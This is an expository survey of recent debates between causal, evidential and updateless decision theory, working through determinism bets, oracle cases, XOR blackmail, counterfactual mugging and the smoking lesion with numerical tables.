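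Ahmed used determinism to construct a bet that CDT seems to get wrong. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* analyses a version in which you are certain of determinism and must either raise your arm or not. Each act counts as accepting a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, rules out your raising your arm.

| | Past and laws rule out raising | They don't |
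|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, the past and the laws didn't rule out your raising it, and you lose $1. If you don't raise it, they did rule it out, and you win $1. But you can't influence the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability *q* that they ruled it out, whichever you do. It values raising your arm at 11*q* − 1 and not raising it at 11*q* − 10, so raising is better by 9 for every *q*. *Causal Decision Theory is false* objects that CDT therefore recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

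Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help here. As you lean towards raising your arm, *q* falls to zero and you become certain you will lose $1. But you still think keeping it down would have lost you $10, so you raise it anyway.

Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a related challenge from Adam Elga, and emphasises that the laws have the status of predictors. If they do, the bet resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where most causal theorists already accept that the agent will foreseeably do badly. One difference is that the laws of physics at least allow the agent to take both boxes after the predictor has filled them, whereas keeping your arm down given the same past would require a small miracle. The agent who loses $1 consoles herself with having avoided a $10 loss that could occur only in a world with different laws.

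The standard account of counterfactuals, which Lewis defended, does allow such a miracle so that the past stays almost the same. Another of Ahmed's bets relies on this. You are 99 per cent confident in a deterministic principle L, which is a law if it is true. You can assert L or deny it, and you get 1 if what you say is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose you are equally likely to do either, whether or not L is true.

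If L is true and you assert it, then on the standard account denying it would have required a miracle that broke L, so the denial would also have been true. If L is true and you deny it, asserting it would have broken L, so the assertion would have been false. An assertion of L would therefore be true only in the worlds where L is true and you assert it, which have a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. A denial would be true in those worlds too, and also in the worlds where L is false, provided that L would be false there whatever you said. That gives denying 0.495 + 0.01 = 0.505, so CDT favours denying L even though you are almost sure it is true.

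A causal theorist could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly. Kment notes that this handles both bets but fails on a variant where you bet on whether the laws, applied to the state the universe *actually* had yesterday, rule out raising your arm. That proposition would have the same truth value whatever you did, so raising your arm would again come out better by 9.

### Kment's compromise and McNamara's contexts

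Kment thinks that orthodox CDT holds the wrong things fixed. It treats the past as independent of the act and lets us suppose that a law fails, even though no decision can affect the laws. On his view, an agent should hold fixed *every* fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and what they imply about how the past and her act are connected. He calls it wishful thinking to consider worlds where such facts differ.

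Kment defines an act's real value as the value of its outcome, provided the act is compatible with all the unaffected facts and, together with them, determines that outcome. The agent maximises expected real value. An act that is incompatible with those facts has no real value, so Kment has her evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. In effect, she keeps only the hypotheses that leave the act possible and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

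If the agent is certain that her choice isn't determined, every hypothesis leaves every act possible, so the weights are the same as in CDT. If she is certain that it is determined, the hypotheses that leave an act possible are exactly those on which she performs it, so the weights are the same as in EDT. If she is unsure, the value of each act is a weighted average of its CDT and EDT values. This gives the right values in Ahmed's bets, −1 for raising her arm and 1 for keeping it down.

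But the proposal also affects the smoker. Suppose the lesion is inborn and her act is still evidence of it after she has examined her desires. If she believes that her choice isn't determined by facts she can't affect, smoking is worth 60 and abstaining 50. If she is certain that it is, smoking is worth 30 and abstaining 70. So as she becomes more confident in determinism, the advice changes from smoking to abstaining. A causal theorist will find it strange that a result in physics could give her a reason to give up a harmless pleasure. Kment accepts that his view conflicts with orthodox CDT in some Newcomb cases. He replaces the usual dominance principle with a restricted one and argues that there are independent reasons to do so.

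McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, keeps the idea that an act's expected causal consequences are what matter. He blames the trouble on the classic formulation of CDT, which doesn't take enough account of how the meaning of counterfactuals varies with context. People do seem to vary what they hold fixed. They may keep the past fixed when asking what would have happened if someone had caught an earlier train, and keep the laws fixed when discussing physics. The bets on the past and on the laws cause trouble for different fixed rules, so a rule that adapts to the context might avoid both problems. Such a rule needs an account of what sets the context for someone deciding alone. If the payoffs set it, the weights are no longer independent of the utilities they multiply.

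### Knowing the future

Egan also uses cases where the agent has information from the future. Suppose you have a time machine and want to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria. You could smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. You have skill, equipment and helpers, so you may think that if you tried to prevent the fire, you would succeed. But you know the fire happened, so you know any attempt to prevent it will fail. Egan thinks CDT wrongly ignores that knowledge. He also says someone who learns from an infallible oracle that a rabid dog will bite her should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbours' dogs.

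Gallow argues that foreknowledge causes CDT no *new* problems. In one of his cases, either your Christmas gift or your sister's contains a toy, and the other contains a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts. An oracle that sees the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy.

Under EDT, putting the sticker on your own gift is worth the full value of the toy, and putting it on your sister's is worth nothing. Under CDT, both acts are worth the same, because the sticker doesn't move the toy. If your gift contains the toy, it would still have contained it had you put the sticker on your sister's, and the oracle's statement would have been false. Since the oracle is reliable, your probability that you have the toy equals your probability *p* of putting the sticker on your own gift. If the toy is worth 100, each act is worth 100*p* under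 CDT, as with the two identical boxes.

Gallow rejects the objection that we should hold the oracle's statement fixed, along with the rest of the past, because the oracle spoke before you chose. Your choice may depend on what the oracle said, and what the oracle said depends on your choice, so he argues that we can't hold everything in your causal past fixed. We should instead imagine that your choice is cut off from its causes and then trace its effects, which is close to Pearl's intervention. Gallow therefore isn't defending every causal theorist, because he adds a requirement to imaging that earlier versions don't mention. He allows that Lewis's version may have new problems with foreknowledge.

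### Recent arguments for CDT

Most of this debate consists of cases and people's reactions to them. DiGiovanni (2026) doubts whether such reactions are reasons to choose a theory, and this doubt applies to the cases of Mary and Paul as much as to the smoker's. Sjölander's 2026 proof compares the average results of following each theory, so it doesn't rely on these reactions. Other recent work looks for a general feature that only CDT has.

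Andrew Bacon (2022) starts from an act's *actual value*, roughly how good the outcome would be if the agent performed it. The actual value of smoking is 10 if the smoker has the inborn lesion and 110 if she doesn't. She doesn't know which, so she takes the average, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110 = 60. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon shows that only following CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, which he regards as the basic quantity for guiding action.

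The two doctors' disagreement about the smoker helps explain why EDT's figure isn't an expectation of this kind. The doctor certain of the lesion values smoking at 10, and the doctor certain of its absence values it at 110. If both are estimating the same unknown quantity, someone who gives their opinions equal weight should estimate it at 60, but EDT conditions the averaged opinion on smoking, which gives 30.

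An evidentialist can accept the arithmetic but deny that she should be estimating actual value. She is calculating the probability-weighted value of the worlds where she smokes, which isn't an estimate of what smoking would achieve. Bacon's argument also assumes there is a fact about what each act would lead to. If smoking gives only a 0.8 chance of the lesion and nothing settles whether she would get it, someone who rejects conditional excluded middle will say that smoking has no single actual value.

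Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that only CDT respects the value of information, the principle that an agent should never expect to do worse by learning something for free before choosing. Mary would gain from a free brain scan. She would shoot only if the scan was clear, so having it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 at her original probabilities, compared with 2 for shooting without it. The smoker who follows EDT would refuse a free test for the lesion. Under CDT she values both taking the test and smoking without it at 60, so she has no reason to avoid the test.

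A general argument from such examples must assume that the test itself is harmless. If asking for the scan made Mary's hand shake, or if a predictor emptied a box whenever someone peeked, CDT could also recommend ignorance. The argument must also assume that the agent expects to revise her beliefs properly and to use the same decision theory afterwards. Even then, an evidentialist may accept that it is sometimes rational to avoid information, since a smoker who takes the test can no longer get good news by abstaining from smoking.

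Brian Hedden (2023) accepts CDT but wants to rename it *counterfactual* decision theory, because people often describe CDT as the advice to choose acts with good effects. A case that Kment adapts from Hitchcock shows the problem with that description. You and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses. Only the first press causes the improvement. You are certain that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press first, you cause the improvement, but the world will improve anyway and you don't care who causes it, so you have no reason to press. CDT gives this answer because the outcome would be equally good whether or not you pressed. Gallow (2024) thinks the new name is unnecessary.

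## From 2009: observations, repeated choices and lists of possible worlds

An agent who takes a test before choosing has to take account of the result and also suppose that she performs each act in turn. Normally, she would account for the result by discarding every world where the test came out differently and dividing the probabilities of the remaining worlds by their sum. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong that she should keep all the worlds and skip the division. This usually makes no difference to which act she should choose, but in a few problems it reverses the recommendation.

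### When the probability of an observation cancels

Suppose the lesion has a probability of 0.5 whatever the smoker does, and a scan shows a shadow in 90 per cent of people with the lesion and 10 per cent of people without it. Half of all people then have a shadow, and a smoker who sees one gives the lesion a probability of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Smoking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20, and abstaining is worth 10. If she doesn't divide by 0.5, her weights are 0.45 and 0.05 for both acts, and the values are 10 and 5. Smoking still ranks higher, and the ranking passes the constant-shift test because both acts' weights sum to 0.5.

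In general, let O be an observation and π a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible observation. Before she observes anything, the policy's value is

V(π) = P(O | π) × V(π | O) + P(not-O | π) × V(π | not-O).

An agent who updates on O compares policies by V(π | O) alone. This gives the same ranking as V(π) if P(O | π) is the same for every policy and the worlds without O contribute the same amount under each. Both conditions hold for the scan, because what she would do on seeing a shadow doesn't affect who has one or what happens to people who don't.

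*What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, explains that an agent can make many choices in a row and still update as usual if she remembers what she has seen and everything else in the problem is a matter of chance. She solves the last choice first and works backwards. This method can fail if she forgets things, or if something around her reacts to her policy before she carries it out.

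The absent-minded driver is a standard example of forgetting. His route has two intersections that look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his expected utility is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². The best policy is *p* = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

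But his policy also affects how many intersections he reaches, which is 1 + *p* on average. With *p* = 2/3, a fraction 0.6 of his arrivals are at the first intersection. If he treats that 0.6 as fixed on reaching an intersection and works out the best *p* for the rest of the journey, he gets 1/3. Yet a driver who used 1/3 throughout would get an average payoff of only 1. One way to avoid the mistake is to choose *p* from the original formula and never revise it.

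### A letter that depends on the reader

In XOR Blackmail, the agent's environment reacts to her policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the case in the paper *Functional Decision Theory*, and *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 LessWrong post by shminux, works out its expected utilities. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can foresee how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse.

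Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake and the probability of termites is 0.01.

| Policy | Termites (0.01) | No termites (0.99) | Chance of letter | Value given letter | Value over all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, −1,000,000 | letter, −1,000 | 0.99 | −1,000 | −10,990 |
| Refuse | letter, −1,000,000 | no letter, 0 | 0.01 | −1,000,000 | −10,000 |

After the letter arrives, an agent who follows EDT compares the figures in the fifth column. Paying would make her certain that she has no termites, and refusing would make her certain that she has them, so she pays. Averaged over all the worlds, however, refusing is better by $990. The chance of termites is 0.01 under both policies, so a policy of paying only makes her hand over $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. *Decisions are not about changing the world* gives the difference as 1,000(1 − *p*) for a termite probability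 of *p*.

The two comparisons disagree because they treat the letter's probability differently. Conditioning divides the payer's loss of 990 in the letter worlds by 0.99 and the refuser's loss of 10,000 by 0.01. It also removes the worlds without a letter, including the one where the payer loses another 10,000 to termites. The post notes that this last case is easy to overlook. Someone who ignored it and also skipped the division would compare −990 with −10,000 and still pay. So an agent can skip the division only if she also includes the worlds that the observation excluded.

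CDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. Whatever probability the agent gives to termites after reading the letter, paying doesn't change whether her house has them, so she would lose $1,000 and gain nothing.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai's proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), is to choose the policy with the highest unconditional expected utility:

V(π) = Σ P(*w* | π) × U(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*.

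The weights for each policy sum to one, because no observation has removed any worlds. The agent's policy can prescribe different acts after different observations, but the observations don't change the weights she uses to judge it. She refuses in the termite case and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

The main objection is that she may have to do something she knows will make her worse off. AlephNeil gives figures for Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver finds the agent stranded in the desert. The driver can tell whether she means to pay once they reach town, and will take her only if she does. Rescue is worth 10 and paying costs 1, so people who pay get 9, while people who wouldn't pay stay in the desert and get 0. But once she is in town, she can have 10 by keeping her money or 9 by paying. Under UDT, she pays. Nobody with a policy of refusing ever reaches town, so P(town |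 refuse) is zero and she can't condition on having arrived when she evaluates that policy.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who has seen the coin land tails loses $100 by paying and gets nothing in return. Tails has a probability of 0.5 under both policies, so this probability would cancel from the comparison if only the tails worlds counted. Paying has the higher value only because of the heads worlds, which she now knows aren't actual.

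*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* acknowledges that this seems paradoxical. Intuitively, what someone should do in a situation doesn't depend on whether she considers it beforehand or is already in it. One reply is that she would have chosen the policy of paying if anyone had asked her before the toss, and that people with this policy are richer on average. A critic can agree that she should have bound herself to pay, given the chance, but still deny that she should pay when nothing binds her.

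The post gives a deeper reply based on the outlook behind UDT, which holds that there is no objective present moment and that an automaton that works the same way as the agent is no different from her in principle. It also holds that when a coin lands, both outcomes happen, in parallel universes. A predictor that works out her choice is then effectively another instance of her making it, and the $100 she pays in one universe earns $10,000 in another. This answers the objection for anyone who accepts the outlook and cares about the other universe, but someone who thinks that heads didn't happen still has no reason to pay.

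In a variant, the predictor uses the thousandth digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent already knows the digit. To judge her policy without updating, she has to give some weight to an impossible world where the digit is different. A commenter on *Decisions are not about changing the world* suggests that she could consult a less capable version of herself that hasn't worked out the digit. But that version would still have to be capable enough to analyse the rest of the problem, and the commenter considers how to do this an open question.

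UDT also leaves open what P(*w* | π) means when the policy and a hidden state share a cause. In the original lesion case, the smoker makes no observation. If she conditions on her policy in the ordinary way, she gets EDT's values, and if she keeps the lesion's probability at 0.5, she gets CDT's. AlephNeil keeps it at 0.5, so UDT advises smoking. Dai imagines the agent as a program whose author controls its code. The predictor in Newcomb's problem only reads the code, but a lesion that makes people smoke must already have determined part of it. UDT treats all of the code as still to be chosen, so it drops the correlation. One commenter, who otherwise praised the explanation, thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer looked like cheating. The complaint has some merit, because the advice to smoke depends on deciding in advance which correlations to keep. UDT avoids dividing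 by the probability of an observation, but this doesn't settle whether to divide by P(S) or by P(S | L).

### Agents that act more than once

Everitt and colleagues keep the division and ask what happens to CDT and EDT when an agent acts repeatedly. One artificial agent they have in mind is a space probe that has to inspect and repair itself. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is what it observes next and has some utility. A hidden state influences both the acts and the percepts throughout. The agent cares about its total utility over a fixed lifetime.

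If *h* is the history so far, all three of their rules value an act *a* by

V(*h*, *a*) = Σ w(*e*) × [U(*e*) + V(*h*, *a*, *e*)], summed over the possible percepts *e*.

The last term is the value of carrying on after *e*. The weights w(*e*) sum to one under each rule, and the rules differ in how much probability they give to a hidden state *s* when calculating those weights:

- The causal rule uses P(*s* | *h*), so the act under consideration is no evidence about the state.
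- The action-evidential rule uses P(*s* | *h*, *a*), so the agent conditions on its next act.
- The policy-evidential rule uses P(*s* | *h*, π), so the agent conditions on everything it plans to do for the rest of its life.

Past acts count as evidence under all three. For instance, a causal agent that smoked yesterday would give the lesion a probability of 0.8 today. CDT has no separate version for whole policies, because planned interventions give no evidence about the state and can't affect a percept that comes before them. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the next percept the same probability as intervening on the next act.

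The two evidential rules disagree in a longer version of the parasite problem. Half the agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10 unless they first see a doctor. The doctor charges 4 and cures it. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten. An infected agent that skips the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. Petting the kitten is worth 1. When they meet one, 80 per cent of infected agents pet it, compared with 20 per cent of healthy agents.

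| Rule | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4.40 | −4 |
| Action-evidential | −4.29 | −4 |
| Policy-evidential | −3.55 | −4 |

Everitt and colleagues report only the causal agent's choice, but the −4.40 follows from their figures, which give the agent a 0.5 chance of losing 10 and a 0.6 chance of gaining 1 from a kitten. An action-evidential agent would leave a kitten alone if it met one, and its chance of having the parasite would then be only 1/21. Before it meets one, it expects to fall ill at once with a probability of 0.4, so skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −4.29. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet as evidence from the start, which lowers its chance of falling ill at once to 10/31, so it stays away from the doctor.

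The 10/31 chance of falling ill at once depends on the model's odd requirement that the agent act at every step. An agent that has already fallen ill must therefore make a second choice, which affects nothing and is equally likely to go either way. Conditioning on the whole policy includes this second choice, which halves the probability of the worlds where the agent falls ill at once, before normalisation. Without it, the chance of falling ill at once would be 20/41, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor.

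The intended reasoning works better if not petting kittens is a trait the agent has whether or not it ever meets one. If 80 per cent of healthy agents and 20 per cent of infected ones have the trait, an agent with the trait has a 0.2 chance of infection, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. An agent that conditions on its policy must therefore decide whether to condition on what it will do or on what it would do in situations that may never arise.

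### Looking into the box, and paying to be predictable

In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box first, the policies have these values when the predictor errs one time in a hundred and the box is full half the time:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
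| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks. Both evidential agents refuse to look. The policy-evidential agent refuses even though looking and then taking one box is also worth $990,000, because it couldn't keep to that plan. If it saw a full box, taking both would be worth $1,001,000 and taking one only $1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent would still choose at every later step, which excludes this one.

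The policy-evidential rule and UDT both evaluate whole policies, but only the policy-evidential agent recalculates after each observation, from the worlds that fit what it has seen. An updateless agent that gave the policies the same initial values would have no reason to avoid looking, since it would take one box even if it saw the million.

In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The contract makes taking only one box the better choice, so the predictor fills the box. The causal agent signs, because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. Both evidential agents don't sign, because they would take one box without the contract and expect $990,000.

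Everitt and colleagues think a decision theory should be judged by "whether you win", meaning whether you get the most utility. They conclude that, by this standard, CDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and EDT does badly in the parasite problems, so neither is the final answer. Causal theorists reject this standard for Newcomb's problem.

They also find that the causal rule depends on how the modeller divides up the uncertainty. Any of their models can be rewritten with a single hidden state by turning everything that was hidden into later chance events. The probabilities of acts and percepts stay the same, so both evidential agents behave as before. But the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one, because an act can no longer be evidence about which hidden state is the true one. In the smoker's case, this replaces an inborn lesion with a chance event that follows her choice,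 which changes the CDT values from 60 and 50 to 30 and 70. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle yet for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

### Eight worlds for a smoker

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, shminux proposes doing without causal reasoning. The post argues that people can't change which world is actual, and that making a decision is only the experience of finding out which one it is. On this view, one only needs to list the possible worlds with their utilities and probabilities, and see which kind of agent does best. With a perfect predictor, for example, there is no world where someone takes both boxes and gets the million.

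The post applies this to the smoking lesion problem, using figures from Yudkowsky and Soares. People with the lesion get cancer 99 per cent of the time, and everyone else gets it 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of smoking or not, having the lesion or not, and getting cancer or not. The post concludes that smokers have the higher expected utility.

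Commenters pointed out that the table gave a utility of 0 to people with neither lesion nor cancer, who should get the million for staying healthy, and that its probabilities didn't sum to one. One commenter said the point of the problem is that the probability of the lesion doesn't depend on smoking, and suggested listing that probability separately. Another objected to the assumption that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, which the original problem doesn't clearly state.

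To rebuild the table, we have to add assumptions about how common the lesion is and how it affects smoking. The version below takes both from the shared example with an inborn lesion, and also assumes that everyone enjoys smoking.

| World | Utility ($) | Probability | EDT weight | CDT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, lesion, cancer | 1,000 | 0.3168 | 0.792 | 0.495 |
| Smokes, lesion, no cancer | 1,001,000 | 0.0032 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
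| Smokes, no lesion, cancer | 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Smokes, no lesion, no cancer | 1,001,000 | 0.0792 | 0.198 | 0.495 |
| Abstains, lesion, cancer | 0 | 0.1782 | 0.297 | 0.495 |
| Abstains, lesion, no cancer | 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Abstains, no lesion, cancer | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Abstains, no lesion, no cancer | 1,000,000 | 0.4158 | 0.693 | 0.495 |

The eight probabilities sum to one over the whole table, and the weights in each of the last two columns sum to one for each act. Under EDT, smoking is worth $207,000 and abstaining $696,000. Under CDT, smoking is worth $501,000 and abstaining $500,000.

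The added figures matter less than they might seem to. Under CDT, smoking is better by $1,000 however common the lesion is. Under EDT, the difference in value between smoking and abstaining is

1,000 − 980,000 × [P(L | S) − P(L | not-S)],

so EDT recommends abstaining if the lesion is more common among smokers by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

The assumption that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking doesn't change either ranking unless the agent knows whether she enjoys it. If she knows she does, she can be sure she has the lesion, so smoking is worth $11,000 and abstaining $10,000 under both theories. When questioned about the table in 2019, shminux defended leaving out the other worlds by saying that a person without the lesion has no reason to consider smoking. This is the tickle defence, which relies on the agent's desires, but the list of eight worlds doesn't include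 them.

### Does a list of worlds hide a causal assumption?

According to the 2018 post, it makes no difference whether the lesion causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, the desire causes the cancer, or the cancer causes the desire. This is right for these three cases, since the act of smoking is harmless in all of them. But, as with the table of four worlds, the probabilities could be the same if the *act* caused the lesion, and abstaining would then be better by $489,000 under CDT, as it is under EDT.

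The same issue came up in the comments on *Counterfactuals*, a 2019 post that compares the lesion with Newcomb's problem. The post simplifies both cases by making the correlations perfect, so everyone who smokes or takes both boxes gains a little and loses a lot, and everyone else does neither. *Counterfactuals* asks why people nevertheless imagine that the prediction would have been different if they had taken both boxes, but that the lesion would have been the same if they had smoked.

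It answers that some links are easier to imagine broken than others. If the lesion affects the brain through hormones, we can imagine that the hormones never arrive and the lesion still causes cancer. If we break the link between the brain and its decision, or between the brain and the prediction, we no longer seem to have the same problem. On this account, what people hold fixed depends partly on the physical set-up and partly on conventions about how to read such stories.

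In the comments, shminux asked why anyone would need this complicated approach when listing the worlds was enough. The post's author replied that they were both cutting the link from the lesion to the choice, but that *Counterfactuals* did so openly. A list of worlds ought to include the link, the author argued, so some unstated processing must happen before the listing starts. shminux answered that the 2018 post tried to write out every assumption.

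The rebuilt table supports the objection. It gives smokers a four-fifths chance of having the lesion, so an agent who compares the smoking worlds with the abstaining worlds should abstain. The weights of 0.495 come from holding the lesion fixed, which is a causal judgement. But for two identical prisoners who reason alike, *Decisions are not about changing the world* keeps the correlation between their choices and lists only the worlds where both cooperate or both defect.

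One commenter described the proposal as a variant of UDT, with the same unsolved problem of how to construct the worlds. For example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. One gets nine times the other's number minus her own, and the other gets ten times the first one's number minus his own. If each has to work out the other's choice to list the worlds, neither ever finishes. shminux replied that one can list all four combinations and their payoffs without simulating anybody, but would have to learn more about the players to assign probabilities. shminux also denied trying to propose a decision theory, and dismissed counterfactual mugging, arguing that people who refuse to pay live in the better world, whereas UDT recommends paying.

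### Beliefs about one's own future acts

The idea of discovering one's decisions returns in a July 2025 LessWrong post, *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* The post argues that a belief such as "I will go to the beach this evening" is an ordinary belief about the world, like "it will rain this evening". The belief would be false if a tsunami closed the beach, if the believer caught a cold, or if she found when evening came that she didn't feel like going. The post is responding to the claim that such a belief has no settled truth for the believer to track, because she makes it true or false herself.

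The post cites the 2018 view as one way to dispel worries about free will, but doesn't depend on it. The post also rejects the assumption that people must believe they will do something before they decide to do it. Normally someone believes she will go to the beach *because* she has decided to.

A commenter considers how an outcome can depend on a decision if everything is determined. Suppose one computation produces 5 and another adds ten to that result to get 15. Both results are fixed, but in a sense the second still depends on the first. A person's decision and its outcome might be related in the same way, so determinism wouldn't make it pointless to ask what depends on her choice.

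The post's argument bears on the older dispute about whether an agent can assign a probability to her own act while deliberating. If "I will smoke" is a belief like any other, the smoker can give it a probability and revise it as she makes up her mind, as EDT requires. The post doesn't propose its own weights, so an agent who accepts everything in it can still follow either theory.
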